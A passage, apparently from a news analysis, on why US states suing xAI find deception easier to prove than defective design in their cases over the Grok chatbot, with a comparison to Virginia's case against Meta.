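Deception is still probably easier to prove than defective design. A plaintiff needs experts to describe a safer version of Grok, and a court willing to treat a chatbot as a product, to show that it was defective. A state can show deception with the companies' public statements and evidence that Grok behaved differently. The states already have much of that evidence, though Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations. They will need the companies' internal records, which they can now demand, to prove that the companies acted wilfully.

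The drawback of this approach is that it punishes xAI more for what it said about Grok than for what Grok did to people. A company that made the same chatbot and promised nothing would be much harder to sue this way. Virginia has nevertheless used the approach against a bigger company, Meta, in a case over the design of Instagram and Facebook that also alleges Meta misled the public. The Virginia Attorney General announced that a federal court had refused to rule for Meta before trial.
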